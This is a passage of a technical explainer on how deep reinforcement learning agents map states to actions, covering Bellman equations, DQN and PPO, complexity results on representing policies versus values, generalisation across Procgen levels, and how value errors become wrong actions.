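# Policy and value maps in deep reinforcement learning: how trained agents link states to actions

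## What are a policy and a value function, and how do they produce an action?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward, without being shown the right ones. At each step the agent acts, its environment changes, and the agent receives a number, the reward, that scores what just happened. Deep reinforcement learning uses neural networks, which let the agent work from raw input such as the pixels of a video game.

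Training usually gives the agent a policy, a value function, or both. A policy links each situation to an action, or to a probability for each possible action. A value function links each situation to the reward the agent can expect from then on. The two depend on each other, because expected reward can guide the choice of action, and a change in how the agent acts changes the reward it can expect.

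### The decision problem

Reinforcement learning usually models the agent's task as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule and a discount factor. For every state $s$ and action $a$, the rule gives the probability of each next state $s'$ and reward $r$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

A state is the full situation of the environment, and an agent often receives only part of it, called an observation. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues trained an agent to play Atari video games from the picture on the screen, without access to the game emulator's complete internal state. A single picture does not show which way a ball is moving, so they treated the history of screens and actions as the state, and in practice fed the agent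 the last four frames.

The agent's objective is the return, the discounted sum of rewards:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks later rewards. Jensen (2023), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*, offers three interpretations of it: the agent cares more about the near future, the task has a $1-\gamma$ chance of ending at every step, or discounting is a tool that makes learning less noisy. Jensen finds the last most compatible with practice, since researchers generally score trained agents without a discount. So even a perfectly accurate value network outputs a number that differs from the score researchers report.

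### V, Q and the Bellman equations

Write $\pi(a|s)$ for the probability that policy $\pi$ picks action $a$ in state $s$. The state value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return of an agent that starts in $s$ and follows $\pi$. The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent takes $a$ first, whatever $\pi$ would have picked, and follows $\pi$ afterwards. V is the average of Q over the policy's own choices, and the advantage A is the difference between them:

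$$V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a|s)\,Q^\pi(s,a) \qquad A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

A positive advantage means that the action is better than what the policy does on average in that state.

These definitions refer to the whole future, which would make them awkward to compute. The Bellman equation for a fixed policy reduces the job to a single step. The value of a state equals the expected reward of the next step plus the discounted value of wherever that step leads:

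$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\big[\,r + \gamma V^\pi(s')\,\big]$$

For the best possible policy, a maximum replaces the average over the policy's choices:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\,\big] \qquad V^*(s) = \max_a Q^*(s,a)$$

An agent with the exact $Q^*$ could act optimally by following the greedy policy, which takes the action with the highest value in every state.

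The value function V always depends on a policy. In Jensen's "cliffworld", a small grid, reaching the goal gives a reward of 50, an ordinary step gives −1, and falling off the cliff that runs along the edge between start and goal gives −100. If the agent moves at random, the cells beside the cliff have low value even when they are close to the goal, because the agent keeps falling off. Every cell in the same grid has high value under the best policy. A low-value area on a value map may therefore reflect a poor policy as much as the terrain.

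### A goal behind a wall

In a smaller maze, entering the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, every other move gives 0, and the discount factor is 0.9. The goal is two cells to the right of the start, but a wall fills the cell between them. The only path to the goal goes three steps up, two right and three down. A dead end lies below the start. Each open cell below shows its optimal value and best action.

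| Left column | Middle column | Right column |
|---|---|---|
| 0.656, right | 0.729, right | 0.810, down |
| 0.590, up | wall | 0.900, down |
| 0.531, up | wall | 1.000, down |
| **start:** 0.478, up | wall | **goal** |
| 0.430, up | wall | wall |

The reward arrives on the eighth step, after seven discounts, so the start has a value of $0.9^7 = 0.478$. The action values there follow from the Bellman equation:

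- A step up, along the path, leads to a cell worth 0.531, so Q is 0.9 × 0.531 = 0.478.
- A step right hits the wall. The agent stays where it is and has lost a step, so Q is 0.9 × 0.478 = 0.430.
- A step down leads into the dead end, worth 0.430, so Q is 0.9 × 0.430 = 0.387.

Under the optimal policy the advantages of these actions are 0, −0.048 and −0.091.

The values rise from the dead end up the left column, across the top and down the right column to the goal, and the policy arrows follow the same path. In the third row, the cells worth 0.531 and 1.000 are only two cells apart on the map, but the agent needs six steps to get from one to the other, so the values change sharply across the wall. An estimate that ignored the wall would give the start a value of 0.90, almost twice the true value, and would assign that value to moving right. An agent acting on this estimate would keep trying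 to move right into the wall and stay where it was. The true margin between the best action and the next best is only 0.048, so even a much smaller error could eliminate it.

A learning agent does not know the rules of the maze and has to get these numbers from experience. In temporal-difference learning it compares, after every step, its estimate for the cell it left with the reward plus the discounted estimate for the cell it reached, and then moves the old estimate part of the way:

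$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,\big]$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size. Suppose all estimates start at zero, $\alpha$ is 1 and the agent walks the path repeatedly. The first trip changes only the cell next to the goal, the second also changes the cell before it, and the start stays at zero until the eighth trip. Jensen shows values spreading backward in the same way in cliffworld simulations. Late in training, a greedy agent had values that looked right near its route but were still wrong in distant cells that it rarely or never visited. Learned value maps are accurate in some places and wrong in others even when training has worked properly.

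### From values or probabilities to an action

An agent can act by computing Q for every available action and taking the action with the largest value. It can't do this with V alone, because knowing that the start is worth 0.478 does not tell it which way to walk unless it also has a model of where each action leads. An agent that always took the action with the largest Q would never find out that its estimates for the other actions were too low, so during training it usually follows an $\varepsilon$-greedy rule, taking a random action with some small probability $\varepsilon$.

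The other way is for a network, called the actor, to output the policy itself as a probability for each action. The agent then draws an action from those probabilities. The value function is used only in training, as a critic. It estimates the expected outcome, and the algorithm judges each action by comparing its actual outcome with that estimate. Deleting the critic after training would not change the agent's behavior.

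### What a deep Q-network computes

The deep Q-network acts greedily, choosing the action with the highest Q-value. Mnih and colleagues shrank each 210 × 160 colour frame to an 84 × 84 grey image and stacked four of these images, giving 28,224 input numbers. Two convolutional layers, which scan the images for local patterns, apply 16 and then 32 small filters. They feed a layer of 256 units, which feeds one output for each valid action, between 4 and 18 depending on the game. Each output is the Q-value of its action. The network computes all the Q-values in a single pass, whereas some earlier designs took the action as an input and needed a separate pass for each one.

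The same basic design still appears in textbooks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a somewhat larger version as its Atari example, with three convolutional layers and 512 units. *Learning to Play* (2026) describes the design as a set of feature recognisers followed by a mapping that can link any feature to any action. The network learns which features to recognise during training, as a by-product of learning accurate Q-values.

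To train the network, the agent stores each transition (state, action, reward, next state) in a memory of the most recent million frames. The algorithm repeatedly draws 32 transitions at random and computes a target for each:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta_{\text{old}})$$

It then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce the squared error $(y - Q(s,a;\theta))^2$, while $\theta_{\text{old}}$, the weights from an earlier iteration, stays fixed. This trains $Q$ toward satisfying the optimal Bellman equation. Only the output for the action the agent took gets a target, but the other outputs also change because they share weights with it.

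A value network is trained on targets that come from its own estimates and change as it learns, whereas the labels in ordinary supervised learning are fixed. Its training data also change with the agent's behavior. In an example from Mnih and colleagues, an agent whose best action is to move left will collect mostly samples from the left-hand side of the screen. If the best action switches to moving right, the samples will come mostly from the right. Training on random samples from a large memory of past experience reduces these swings.

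During training, Mnih and colleagues replaced every positive reward with +1 and every negative reward with −1 so that they could use the same learning rate for every game. As they acknowledged, the agent therefore cannot distinguish large rewards from small ones. Its Q-values predict something like a discounted count of scoring events rather than points. With these choices, the 2013 system beat all earlier methods on six of seven games and a human expert on three.

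### What a PPO actor-critic computes

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a policy network with the help of a critic. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced it at OpenAI in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), and it is still widely used. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) still starts from the PPO objective, including its learned value function.

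The inputs and outputs depend on the task. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) ran PPO on Procgen, a set of 16 small video games. The agent receives one 64 × 64 colour image and has 15 actions, so the actor outputs 15 probabilities. The critic outputs a single number, V. On simulated robots, where actions are continuous, the actor of Schulman and colleagues gave the mean of a bell curve, and the agent drew its movement from that curve.

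Actor and critic can be separate networks. Schulman and colleagues kept them separate on the robot tasks, with two layers of 64 units for the actor. They can also share most of their layers: a common body turns the observation into a representation, and two small output layers, or heads, read the policy and the value from it. With separate networks, errors in the value estimate never directly alter the actor's weights. With a shared body they do, and training needs one objective that covers both jobs:

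$$L = L^{\text{CLIP}} - c_1\,(V(s) - V^{\text{target}})^2 + c_2\,S$$

The first term improves the policy, and the second penalises value errors. $S$ is the policy's entropy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its probabilities and keeps it exploring. The constant $c_1$ sets how strongly the value task shapes the shared layers, and has no role when the policy and value function use separate networks.

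Each round of training begins with the current policy acting for a fixed number of steps, often in many copies of the environment at once. The algorithm then estimates the advantage of every action taken, using the critic's one-step errors:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t) \qquad \hat{A}_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets how much the estimate depends on the critic. At $\lambda = 0$, the estimate uses one real reward and the critic's prediction of the rest. At $\lambda = 1$, it adds up all the recorded rewards and uses the critic's predictions only at the two ends of the recording.

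The policy update makes actions with positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, within limits. If $\rho$ is the action's new probability divided by its old one, the objective is

$$L^{\text{CLIP}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(\rho\hat{A},\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}\big)\big]$$

With $\epsilon = 0.2$, if an action had probability 0.30 and a positive advantage, raising its probability above 0.36 brings no further gain in the objective. If its advantage was negative, lowering its probability below 0.24 brings no further gain. On seven simulated robot tasks with three runs each, Schulman and colleagues got a score of 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without any limit, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. The second score was below zero because of a single task, a running cheetah.

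In the wall maze, the step up would have a positive advantage while the actor still sometimes chose other moves, and the update would make that step more likely. Once the actor always goes up, the advantage of going up is zero and the update stops favoring it. The critic estimates V for the actor's current policy, as in the fixed-policy Bellman equation, so its target changes as the actor learns. A deep Q-network tries to estimate the values of the best policy, even while it collects data with some random moves. Value maps from the two kinds of agent therefore show different quantities, which matters when comparing them.

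### From one maze to many levels

A table could hold the nine numbers that describe the maze above. But a table stores each state separately, so updating one entry leaves the others unchanged. With 28,224 pixel values per input, hardly any input comes up twice, and Mnih and colleagues called the approach "totally impractical" for this reason. A network has a fixed number of weights, roughly 1.7 million in the textbook version with six actions, and every update shifts its outputs for many inputs, so it can assign a value to a screen it has never received. That value can be badly wrong, because each update corrects errors only on the examples it uses.

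Whether the guesses hold up is something researchers test with families of similar environments. A level is one member of such a family, for instance one maze layout. In Procgen a random seed determines the level, including its layout, its artwork and where the objects appear. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) puts this formally as a contextual Markov decision process: a context, here the seed, stays fixed within an episode and settles everything about the level except the available actions. The agent practises on a training set of levels, and researchers then measure it on a test set without further training. The generalisation gap is the difference in average return:

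$$\text{GenGap}(\pi) = \text{average return on training levels} - \text{average return on test levels}$$

*How the level sampling process impacts zero-shot generalisation in deep reinforcement learning* (2023) writes the same quantity as a difference between two averages of V. Here V is the policy's actual return, and the critic's estimate of it may be very inaccurate.

A small gap doesn't prove that an agent is skilled, so it should be read alongside the test score. The survey points out that a policy that acts at random probably has a gap of zero, and Cobbe and colleagues found games where the gap was small only because the agent did poorly everywhere.

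With a single maze, we can't tell whether an agent has memorised a route or learned a general rule. An agent that had memorised "three up, two right, three down" would earn the same 0.478 as one that had learned to look for the opening in a wall. If the opening moved to the bottom, the first agent would earn nothing. Training on more levels makes memorising harder. Cobbe and colleagues trained PPO agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels per game, for 200 million steps each. The agents strongly overfitted small sets in almost every game, and closing the gap between their scores on training levels and new levels took as many as 10,000 training levels. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and Schulman, 2018) had already reported substantial overfitting in one game, CoinRun, below 4,000 training levels and noticeable overfitting even at 16,000.

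The 2019 experiments also included a version closer to how people play an ordinary video game. The agent played the levels in a fixed order and moved on only when it finished one. In most games it became competent at the first several levels, but when Cobbe and colleagues shuffled the order, they found it had learned almost nothing about the levels in general.

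## Do a policy and a value function need the same information about a state?

A policy and a value function often need different information about a state. In the wall maze, "up" is the best action in four cells of the left column, but the values of those cells differ, ranging from 0.430 to 0.590. A policy network could treat the four cells as the same, while a value network has to distinguish them. This matters when the actor and critic share a representation, because information that only the value estimate needs can influence the choice of action.

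Theorists have studied how large a circuit or network must be to represent the best policy and its value. Their results give some reason to think that values are harder to represent than policies. In experiments on trained agents, the extra information needed for values is often specific to the training levels.

### Simple rules can produce complicated values

Applying a simple transition rule repeatedly can be enough to make a value function complicated. Dong, Luo and colleagues showed this in *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) with a task that has two actions and a single number between 0 and 1 as its state. The graph of the transition rule has a few straight pieces and the reward is also simple, but the optimal Q-function has exponentially many pieces. Networks made of the most common kind of unit compute functions with straight pieces, so they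 generally need to be larger to represent a function with more pieces.

A value function depends on where the agent will be many steps later, so it can be far more jagged than the rule that moves the agent one step. For example, suppose the rule doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole-number part. Its graph has two straight pieces. Applying the rule twice gives a graph with four pieces, and applying it ten times gives one with 1,024.

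In *On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Huang and Russell (2023) objected that this task is very special and that counting pieces does not work for functions in general. They used Boolean circuits instead, which are networks of AND, OR and NOT gates. They call a function simple if circuits of a fixed depth can compute it with a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with the length of the input. Complexity theorists call the class of such functions AC⁰.

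In the first example, the state is a string of bits. At each step, the agent chooses two bits to flip, and it receives a reward of 1 at every step on which all the bits are 0. Small circuits can compute both how an action changes the bits and what reward the agent receives. But flipping two bits never changes whether the number of 1s is odd or even, so the agent can reach the reward only if it starts with an even number of 1s. A circuit that computes the value must therefore determine whether the number of 1s is even, and circuits of fixed depth need exponentially many gates to do that.

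Zhu and colleagues did not analyse the policy, but a simple one is optimal. It flips any two 1s at each step and, once none are left, names the same bit twice so that nothing changes. If a single 1 remains, the reward was unreachable from the start and every action is equally good. The policy can therefore act optimally without information about whether the reward is reachable, which the value function needs.

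Their main theorem covers a larger family of tasks, in which a counter moves along the string and the agent decides at each position whether to flip the bit. The value depends on how many bits differ from a target string. The optimal policy in their proof compares only the bit at the counter with its target.

### A hard policy and an easy one

Counting bits is hard for AC⁰ circuits but easy for neural networks, whose units add up their inputs. *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (Feng and Zhong, 2023) therefore presents two tasks designed so that the gap would also hold for networks. In the first, both the policy and the value function are hard to represent, and in the second, only the value function is.

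The hard policy comes from 3-SAT, a standard computer science problem. Given a formula made of clauses such as "A or B or not C", the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. A proposed choice is quick to check, but deciding whether one exists is NP-complete, which means that a fast general method would also give a fast method for every other problem whose solutions are quick to check.

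In the task, the state contains a formula, the current settings of its variables and a step counter. On the first step the agent either gives up, which eventually pays 0.5, or tries. If it tries, it sets the variables one by one and receives 1 at the end if the formula is true and 0 if it is not. The action values on the first step are:

| Formula | Q of trying | Q of giving up | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
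| Some setting makes it true | 1 | 0.5 | try |
| No setting makes it true | 0 | 0.5 | give up |

The model of this task (its transition rule and reward) is in AC⁰, because computing it only requires updating one variable at a time and checking the formula once every variable is set. But an agent that always takes the best first action has in effect solved 3-SAT, as has a network that outputs the correct Q-value for trying. Feng and Zhong proved that computing the optimal policy and computing the optimal value are both NP-complete for this task, and they extended the construction to every other NP-complete problem.

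The example with an easy policy uses the circuit value problem, the problem of finding what a given Boolean circuit outputs. The state holds a circuit and a list of its nodes, each marked 0, 1 or unknown. An action picks a node, and the environment fills in that node's value if its inputs are known. The agent earns a reward if the output gate evaluates to 1.

To act well, the agent only has to keep picking nodes whose inputs are known until the output gate has a result, so its policy doesn't have to predict that result. Feng and Zhong showed that an optimal policy is in AC⁰, like the model. By contrast, the value of the starting state is positive if the circuit will output 1 and zero if it will output 0, so a value network has to evaluate the whole circuit before the agent takes a step. This problem is P-complete. An ordinary computer can solve it in reasonable time, but most theorists believe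 that doing many parts of the work at once, as a network with a fixed number of layers does, can't speed it up much.

Feng and Zhong extended both results to networks with a fixed number of layers and a width that grows polynomially with the input size. These networks can represent the model in both tasks and the policy in the circuit task. If the complexity class TC⁰ differs from both NP and P, as is widely believed, they cannot represent the policy in the 3-SAT task or the value function in either task. The same limits apply to transformers, the type of network behind language models.

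Because the greedy policy for $Q^*$ is optimal, an optimal policy is never much harder to compute than $Q^*$ when the number of actions is manageable. However, $Q^*$ can be much harder to compute than an optimal policy, as the circuit task shows.

### From constructed tasks to ordinary ones

These results don't show that ordinary tasks have the same structure. Feng and Zhong built their tasks around problems already known to be hard, and their theorems concern exact answers for every possible input as inputs grow longer. A video game has inputs of a fixed size, an agent visits only some of its states, and a rough value is often good enough. The ranking from model to policy to value also has exceptions. If no state gives a reward, every value is zero and every policy is optimal, however complicated the transitions are. Feng and Zhong acknowledge this case but consider it atypical.

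Both groups looked for the ranking in MuJoCo, a physics simulator with simple robots. Zhu and colleagues trained an agent in each of five environments, including a four-legged "ant" and a one-legged hopper, and recorded its behavior. They fitted small networks, with two layers of 32 units, to the transition rule, the reward and the agent's Q-values. Over five runs per environment, the relative error was consistently much larger for Q than for the transition rule or the reward. The result held for several other network sizes, and when they estimated Q from actual returns instead of using the agent's critic.

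They did not include the policy in this comparison, but Feng and Zhong did, using up to 300,000 recorded examples in each of four environments. In every environment and for every network size, the policy was harder to fit than the model but easier than Q.

This is reasonable support for the ranking, though weaker than it looks. The "optimal" policy and values came from a trained agent, whose policy was already the output of a neural network and so may be easy for another network to copy. The errors also depend both on what a network of a given size can represent and on what training found.

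### Where policy networks run out of expressive power

Graph neural networks allow a more precise analysis, because logicians have worked out which properties they can compute. Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner (2025), in *Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods*, trained them on ten planning domains. A domain is a family of puzzles with the same rules and different objects, such as stacking blocks or delivering packages by truck and plane. The network passes information back and forth between objects and the facts that mention them, so it can handle any number of objects. The actor and the critic shared this network. (The paper cites nothing later than 2023, so the experiments may be older than its December 2025 date.)

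The agent trained on small puzzles and was tested on larger ones. In the Blocks domain, for example, it trained on 4 to 7 blocks and was tested on 8 to 17. The learned policies solved all or nearly all of the test puzzles in six of the ten domains. The exceptions were Logistics, Grid, Reward and Spanner.

The agent did poorly on Logistics partly because its network could not express information the policy needs: whether the vehicle carrying a package is already in the package's destination city. Stating this relation in logic takes three variables, and graph networks of this kind can compute only properties that can be stated with two. One version of the agent solved 36% of the test puzzles, and this rose to 91% when Ståhlberg and colleagues added the missing information to the input.

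The objective caused the remaining failures. Finding the shortest plan in Logistics is NP-hard, so no compact policy can be optimal on every puzzle, though some compact policies can solve every puzzle. Ståhlberg and colleagues changed the objective from reaching the goal quickly to reaching it without going in circles, and the agent then solved all the test puzzles. They attribute the failures in Grid to the same two causes but have not yet confirmed this with the same fixes. In Reward, where the agent collects items in a grid, the nearest item was sometimes farther away than a 30-layer network can measure.

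So the kind of hardness that Feng and Zhong built into their 3-SAT task also appears in standard benchmarks, but it doesn't always matter. Finding shortest plans is NP-hard in Blocks too, yet the policy solved all 23 test puzzles. On the 16 puzzles for which a conventional planning program could find the shortest plan, one version of the policy found plans of the same length.

In these experiments the critic was also less reliable than the actor. An agent that followed the critic's values failed on three Blocks puzzles that the actor solved. In Spanner, the agent must collect tools on its way to a row of nuts and gets stuck if it arrives with too few. The network can recognise such dead ends, but training had sampled too few of them. When Ståhlberg and colleagues replaced the learned critic with exact values, the share of solved puzzles rose from 68% to 100%, which shows that the policy network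 had been capable of the right behavior but had learned from wrong values.

### Same action, different values

With pixel input and many levels, two states can call for the same action but have different values. Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with two levels of Ninja, one of the Procgen games. Both levels open with the same arrangement of agent, bombs and platform, and in both the agent should move right, toward the goal. But a PPO agent takes 24 steps to finish the level with a black background and 50 to finish the one with a blue background.

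The goal gives a reward of 10, so with a discount factor of 0.999 the opening screens have values of about 9.8 and 9.5. The layout on the screen doesn't show how long the level is. A value network can get both values right only by identifying the level, for instance by its background, and using the length it learned in training. This doesn't help on a new level, where the background doesn't indicate the length. If the actor and the critic share a representation, the policy may come to depend on the background as well.

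Raileanu and Fergus found signs of such memorising. Along one Ninja level, the value estimate of a PPO agent trained on 200 levels rose almost in a straight line with each step, as if it encoded the number of steps remaining, while the estimate of an agent trained on 10,000 levels did not. They also trained PPO agents on six sets of levels, ranging in size from 200 to 10,000. Agents trained on more levels scored better on new levels and had larger value errors at the end of training. This fits their argument but doesn't prove it, because training on more levels would make values harder to memorise and improve generalisation even if neither effect caused the other.

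Their method, DAAC, keeps the policy network separate from the critic, which predicts values as usual. The policy network also predicts the advantage of the chosen action, which gives it a richer training signal without requiring it to predict the value. Advantages depend much less on the length of a level than values do. In the wall maze, the values rise along the best path while the advantage of the best action stays at zero.

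A further version, IDAAC, is meant to remove information about time from the policy's representation. An additional network receives the representations of two observations from the same episode and learns to predict which came first. The policy network learns to produce representations from which the order can't be predicted.

Raileanu and Fergus tested both methods on the 16 Procgen games with 200 training levels, 25 million steps and ten runs. The strongest competing method was phasic policy gradient (PPG), which Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues introduced in 2020. The table sets the score of ordinary PPO to 100.

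| Method | Training levels | All levels |
|---|---|---|
| PPG | 144.5 | 152.2 |
| DAAC | 131.0 | 162.3 |
| IDAAC | 132.2 | 163.7 |

Most of the gain on new levels came from DAAC. The extra step in IDAAC added 1.4 points, well within the variation between runs. In a more direct test of the argument, on four games, the separate policy network did worse on new levels when it predicted values instead of advantages. A shared network with an added advantage output also did worse than DAAC.

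### Measuring what the actor and critic extract

Raileanu and Fergus inferred from scores what the networks had stored. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, measured it. They used mutual information, which expresses how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) - H(X,Y)$$

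Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and the result is zero when $X$ and $Y$ are unrelated. $Z$ is a network's representation of an observation, and $Z'$ is its representation one step later. Garcin and colleagues measured how well $Z$ identifies the training level $L$, how well $Z$ predicts the return $V$ from that point on, how well $Z$ and $Z'$ together identify the action $A$ taken between them, and how well $Z$ and $Z'$ can be recognised as consecutive.

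An imaginary assembly line illustrates what to expect. The agent inspects parts one at a time and accepts or rejects each one. A correct decision brings a higher reward than a mistake, and accepting a defective part ends the episode. Each level sets the parts' specifications, number and order.

Suppose a correct decision earns 1 and there is no discounting. An agent that makes no mistakes has a value of 3 when three parts are left and 8 when eight are left. The correct action for a good part is "accept" in both cases, so the policy doesn't need the number of parts left. But with three parts left, the value is 3 whether the current part is good or defective, so a representation that holds only the value doesn't help the agent choose an action. An agent with only that representation would do best to reject every part, since rejecting keeps the episode going.

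Garcin and colleagues define an optimal representation as one that keeps everything the network needs for its task in as few distinct states as possible. On the assembly line, the actor needs only two states, "accept" and "reject", while the critic needs one for every possible value. They conclude that a shared representation will generally not be optimal for both. This conclusion depends on requiring maximal compression. A network with enough room can store both kinds of information, and real networks compress far less than the definition requires.

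To test the prediction, they trained PPO on the 16 Procgen games, again with 200 levels and 25 million steps, once with a shared representation and once with separate ones for the policy and the value function. The table shows how much information each separate representation held compared with the shared one.

| Information | Actor | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Which level it is, $I(Z;L)$ | −20% | +35% |
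| Return from here on, $I(Z;V)$ | +37% | +41% |
| Action between two steps, $I((Z,Z');A)$ | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two steps are consecutive, $I(Z;Z')$ | −96% | +324% |

The actor became better at registering actions and lost almost all information linking one moment to the next. The critic showed the opposite changes and also became better at identifying levels. This matches the assembly line example, where knowing that the current part is good does not help predict the next part, while a value of 8 now means a value of 7 one step later. Only the rise in value information in the actor is surprising, because the value task no longer trains its network.

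Using separate networks for the actor and critic also improved scores on both training and new levels. The extra weights do not explain the gain, since the separate networks also beat a shared network with four times as many weights. However, the shared network went through each batch of data three times, while the separate actor went through it once and the separate critic nine times. This may explain some of the difference between actor and critic.

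The schedule may also help explain a disagreement with earlier work. Raileanu and Fergus reported, citing the PPG experiments, that simply splitting PPO into two networks makes training much worse, with no progress on many tasks. They added the advantage output to solve this problem. Garcin and colleagues did not need this addition, and predicting advantages in the actor made no noticeable difference to performance in their experiments. Together, the two studies suggest that keeping the value signal out of the actor matters more than training the actor to predict advantages.

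### Level information and the generalisation gap

Level information matters because it limits how far an agent can overfit. Garcin and colleagues adapted an earlier theorem to show that

$$\text{GenGap} \le \sqrt{\frac{2D^2}{|L|}\, I(Z_A;L)}$$

where $Z_A$ is the actor's representation, $|L|$ is the number of training levels and $D$ is a constant such that values always lie between $-D/2$ and $D/2$. The gap here compares the training levels with the full range of levels. If the actor's representation contains no information about which level it is in, the policy can't treat training levels differently from others, and the bound is zero.

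In a game like Ninja, where returns lie between 0 and 10, $D$ is 20. An actor that could identify each of 200 equally common training levels would have $I(Z_A;L) = \ln 200 \approx 5.3$, so the ceiling would be about 4.6 points out of 10. With 10,000 levels, the ceiling drops to about 0.9, even for an actor that recognises them all. This agrees with Cobbe and colleagues' finding that the gap closes only with thousands of levels.

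The bound is only an upper limit, so an actor with a lot of level information may still generalise well. Because the bound scales with the square root of level information, a 20% reduction in that information lowers it by only about 11%. Level information can rarely fall to zero. If one assembly line has more defective parts than another, the state "reject" comes up more often there, so even the perfect two-state representation carries a little information about the level.

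### When value information helps the actor

PPG seems to contradict all of this. It keeps separate networks and mostly trains much like PPO. In a periodic second phase, however, it trains an extra output on the actor's network to predict values, while a penalty keeps the policy close to what it was. PPG beat PPO by a wide margin, even on new levels, where it should have done badly if value information makes an actor overfit.

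Garcin and colleagues calculated how much of the level information available in the observations each actor extracts. Separating the actor and critic networks reduced this share by 20% only in PPO, where it fell from 65% to 52%. The share rose from 70% to 75.5% in PPG and barely changed in a close variant of PPG. In all three algorithms, the separate critic extracted more level information than the actor.

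Garcin and colleagues attribute PPG's success to the data it uses in the second phase. Some value information is specific to one level, such as "black background, so 24 steps left", and some holds on every level, such as "close to the goal". In their setup, PPG collected data over 32 rounds of ordinary training before each second phase, so the actor learned about values from a batch 32 times as large as one round's and much more varied. Information specific to one level helps little in predicting values across such a batch.

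They tested this by varying the batch size. The additional training updates accounted for most of the rise in level information. Performance and the actor's value information improved only when the batches were large and varied. They propose that what an actor learns to predict matters less than whether that knowledge holds across levels.

The other experiments mostly fit this idea. Randomly altering the training images, which makes the data more varied, helped all three algorithms. Teaching the actor to predict the environment's dynamics helped PPG and its variant but not PPO, which learns from small batches. MICo, which arranges representations according to differences in value, generally made performance worse. In PPO, it raised the share of level information in the actor from 52% to 85%.

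### The critic also changes what the actor gets to see

It is still unclear why the separate PPO actor held 37% more value information than the shared network, even though it was not trained to predict values. The critic can influence this actor only through the advantage estimates.

Garcin and colleagues considered two explanations. The advantage estimates might train the actor's network to extract value information from a screen, or they might change the agent's behavior so that it visits places where the screen contains more of this information. Under the first explanation, the actor should extract a larger share of the available information, but the share was 89% in the shared network and 90% in the separate actor, a difference well within the margin of error. The observations themselves, however, contained more information about value. In PPO at least, the critic seems to have changed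 the data rather than the way the actor processes them.

The actor's representation was only partly specialised. Even without a value task, it retained about nine tenths of the value information it could have extracted. These shares are approximate because the method sometimes underestimates how much information a raw image contains.

Changes to the critic had similar effects. When Garcin and colleagues applied MICo to the critic alone, the agent usually collected observations that contained more information about value, and it generally performed worse. Training the actor to predict advantages had made no difference on its own, but combining it with MICo in the critic sharply improved performance, and the observations then contained less information about value. They suggest that the actor's extra task cancelled the critic's influence on exploration. They could not separate the two explanations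 for PPG, because its actor learns about values directly.

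## How does an error in value become a wrong action?

A greedy agent uses only the order of its Q-values. If all the estimates in a state are too high by the same amount, the agent still picks the right action. It picks a wrong one when the errors favor a worse action over the best one by more than the difference in their true values, which is often very small. Training adds to the problem because each update also changes the network's outputs in many states it wasn't correcting.

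### The action gap

The action gap of a state is the difference in Q between its best and second-best actions. At the start of the wall maze, it is 0.048, the cost of wasting one step by walking into the wall. If the goal pays 1 and is $n$ steps away, the best action is worth $\gamma^{n-1}$ and a wasted step is worth $\gamma^n$, so

$$\text{gap} = \gamma^{n-1} - \gamma^n = \gamma^{n-1}(1-\gamma)$$

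With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $n = 8$, the gap is 0.048, as in the maze. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a goal 100 steps away, it is 0.0037. The gap shrinks with distance because each extra step discounts both values by the same factor.

An agent chooses the wrong action if it underestimates the better action and overestimates the worse one, each by just over half the gap between their true values. Suppose a network estimates "up" at 0.453 when its true value is 0.478, and "right" at 0.455 when its true value is 0.430. Both estimates are within 6% of the true values, yet the agent moves right and walks into the wall. At $\gamma = 0.99$, errors of about half a percent would be enough.

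The gap in value between the best action and the next best is larger where a mistake does more than waste time. In Jensen's cliffworld, stepping over the edge gives a reward of −100, so even a crude estimate keeps the agent away from it. The gap is smaller where the agent acts many times a second. *Increasing the Action Gap* (Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2015) uses a simulated bicycle that the agent steers a hundred times a second. A successful ride takes 50,000 steps or more, so a single action hardly affects the outcome.

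### How much a greedy agent can lose

A classical result limits the damage. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, credited it to Bertsekas (1987) and tightened it slightly. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest error in an estimate of $V^*$ (not the exploration rate), and let $\pi$ be the policy that looks one step ahead and picks the action that seems best. Then in every state

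$$V^*(s) - V^\pi(s) \le \frac{2\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

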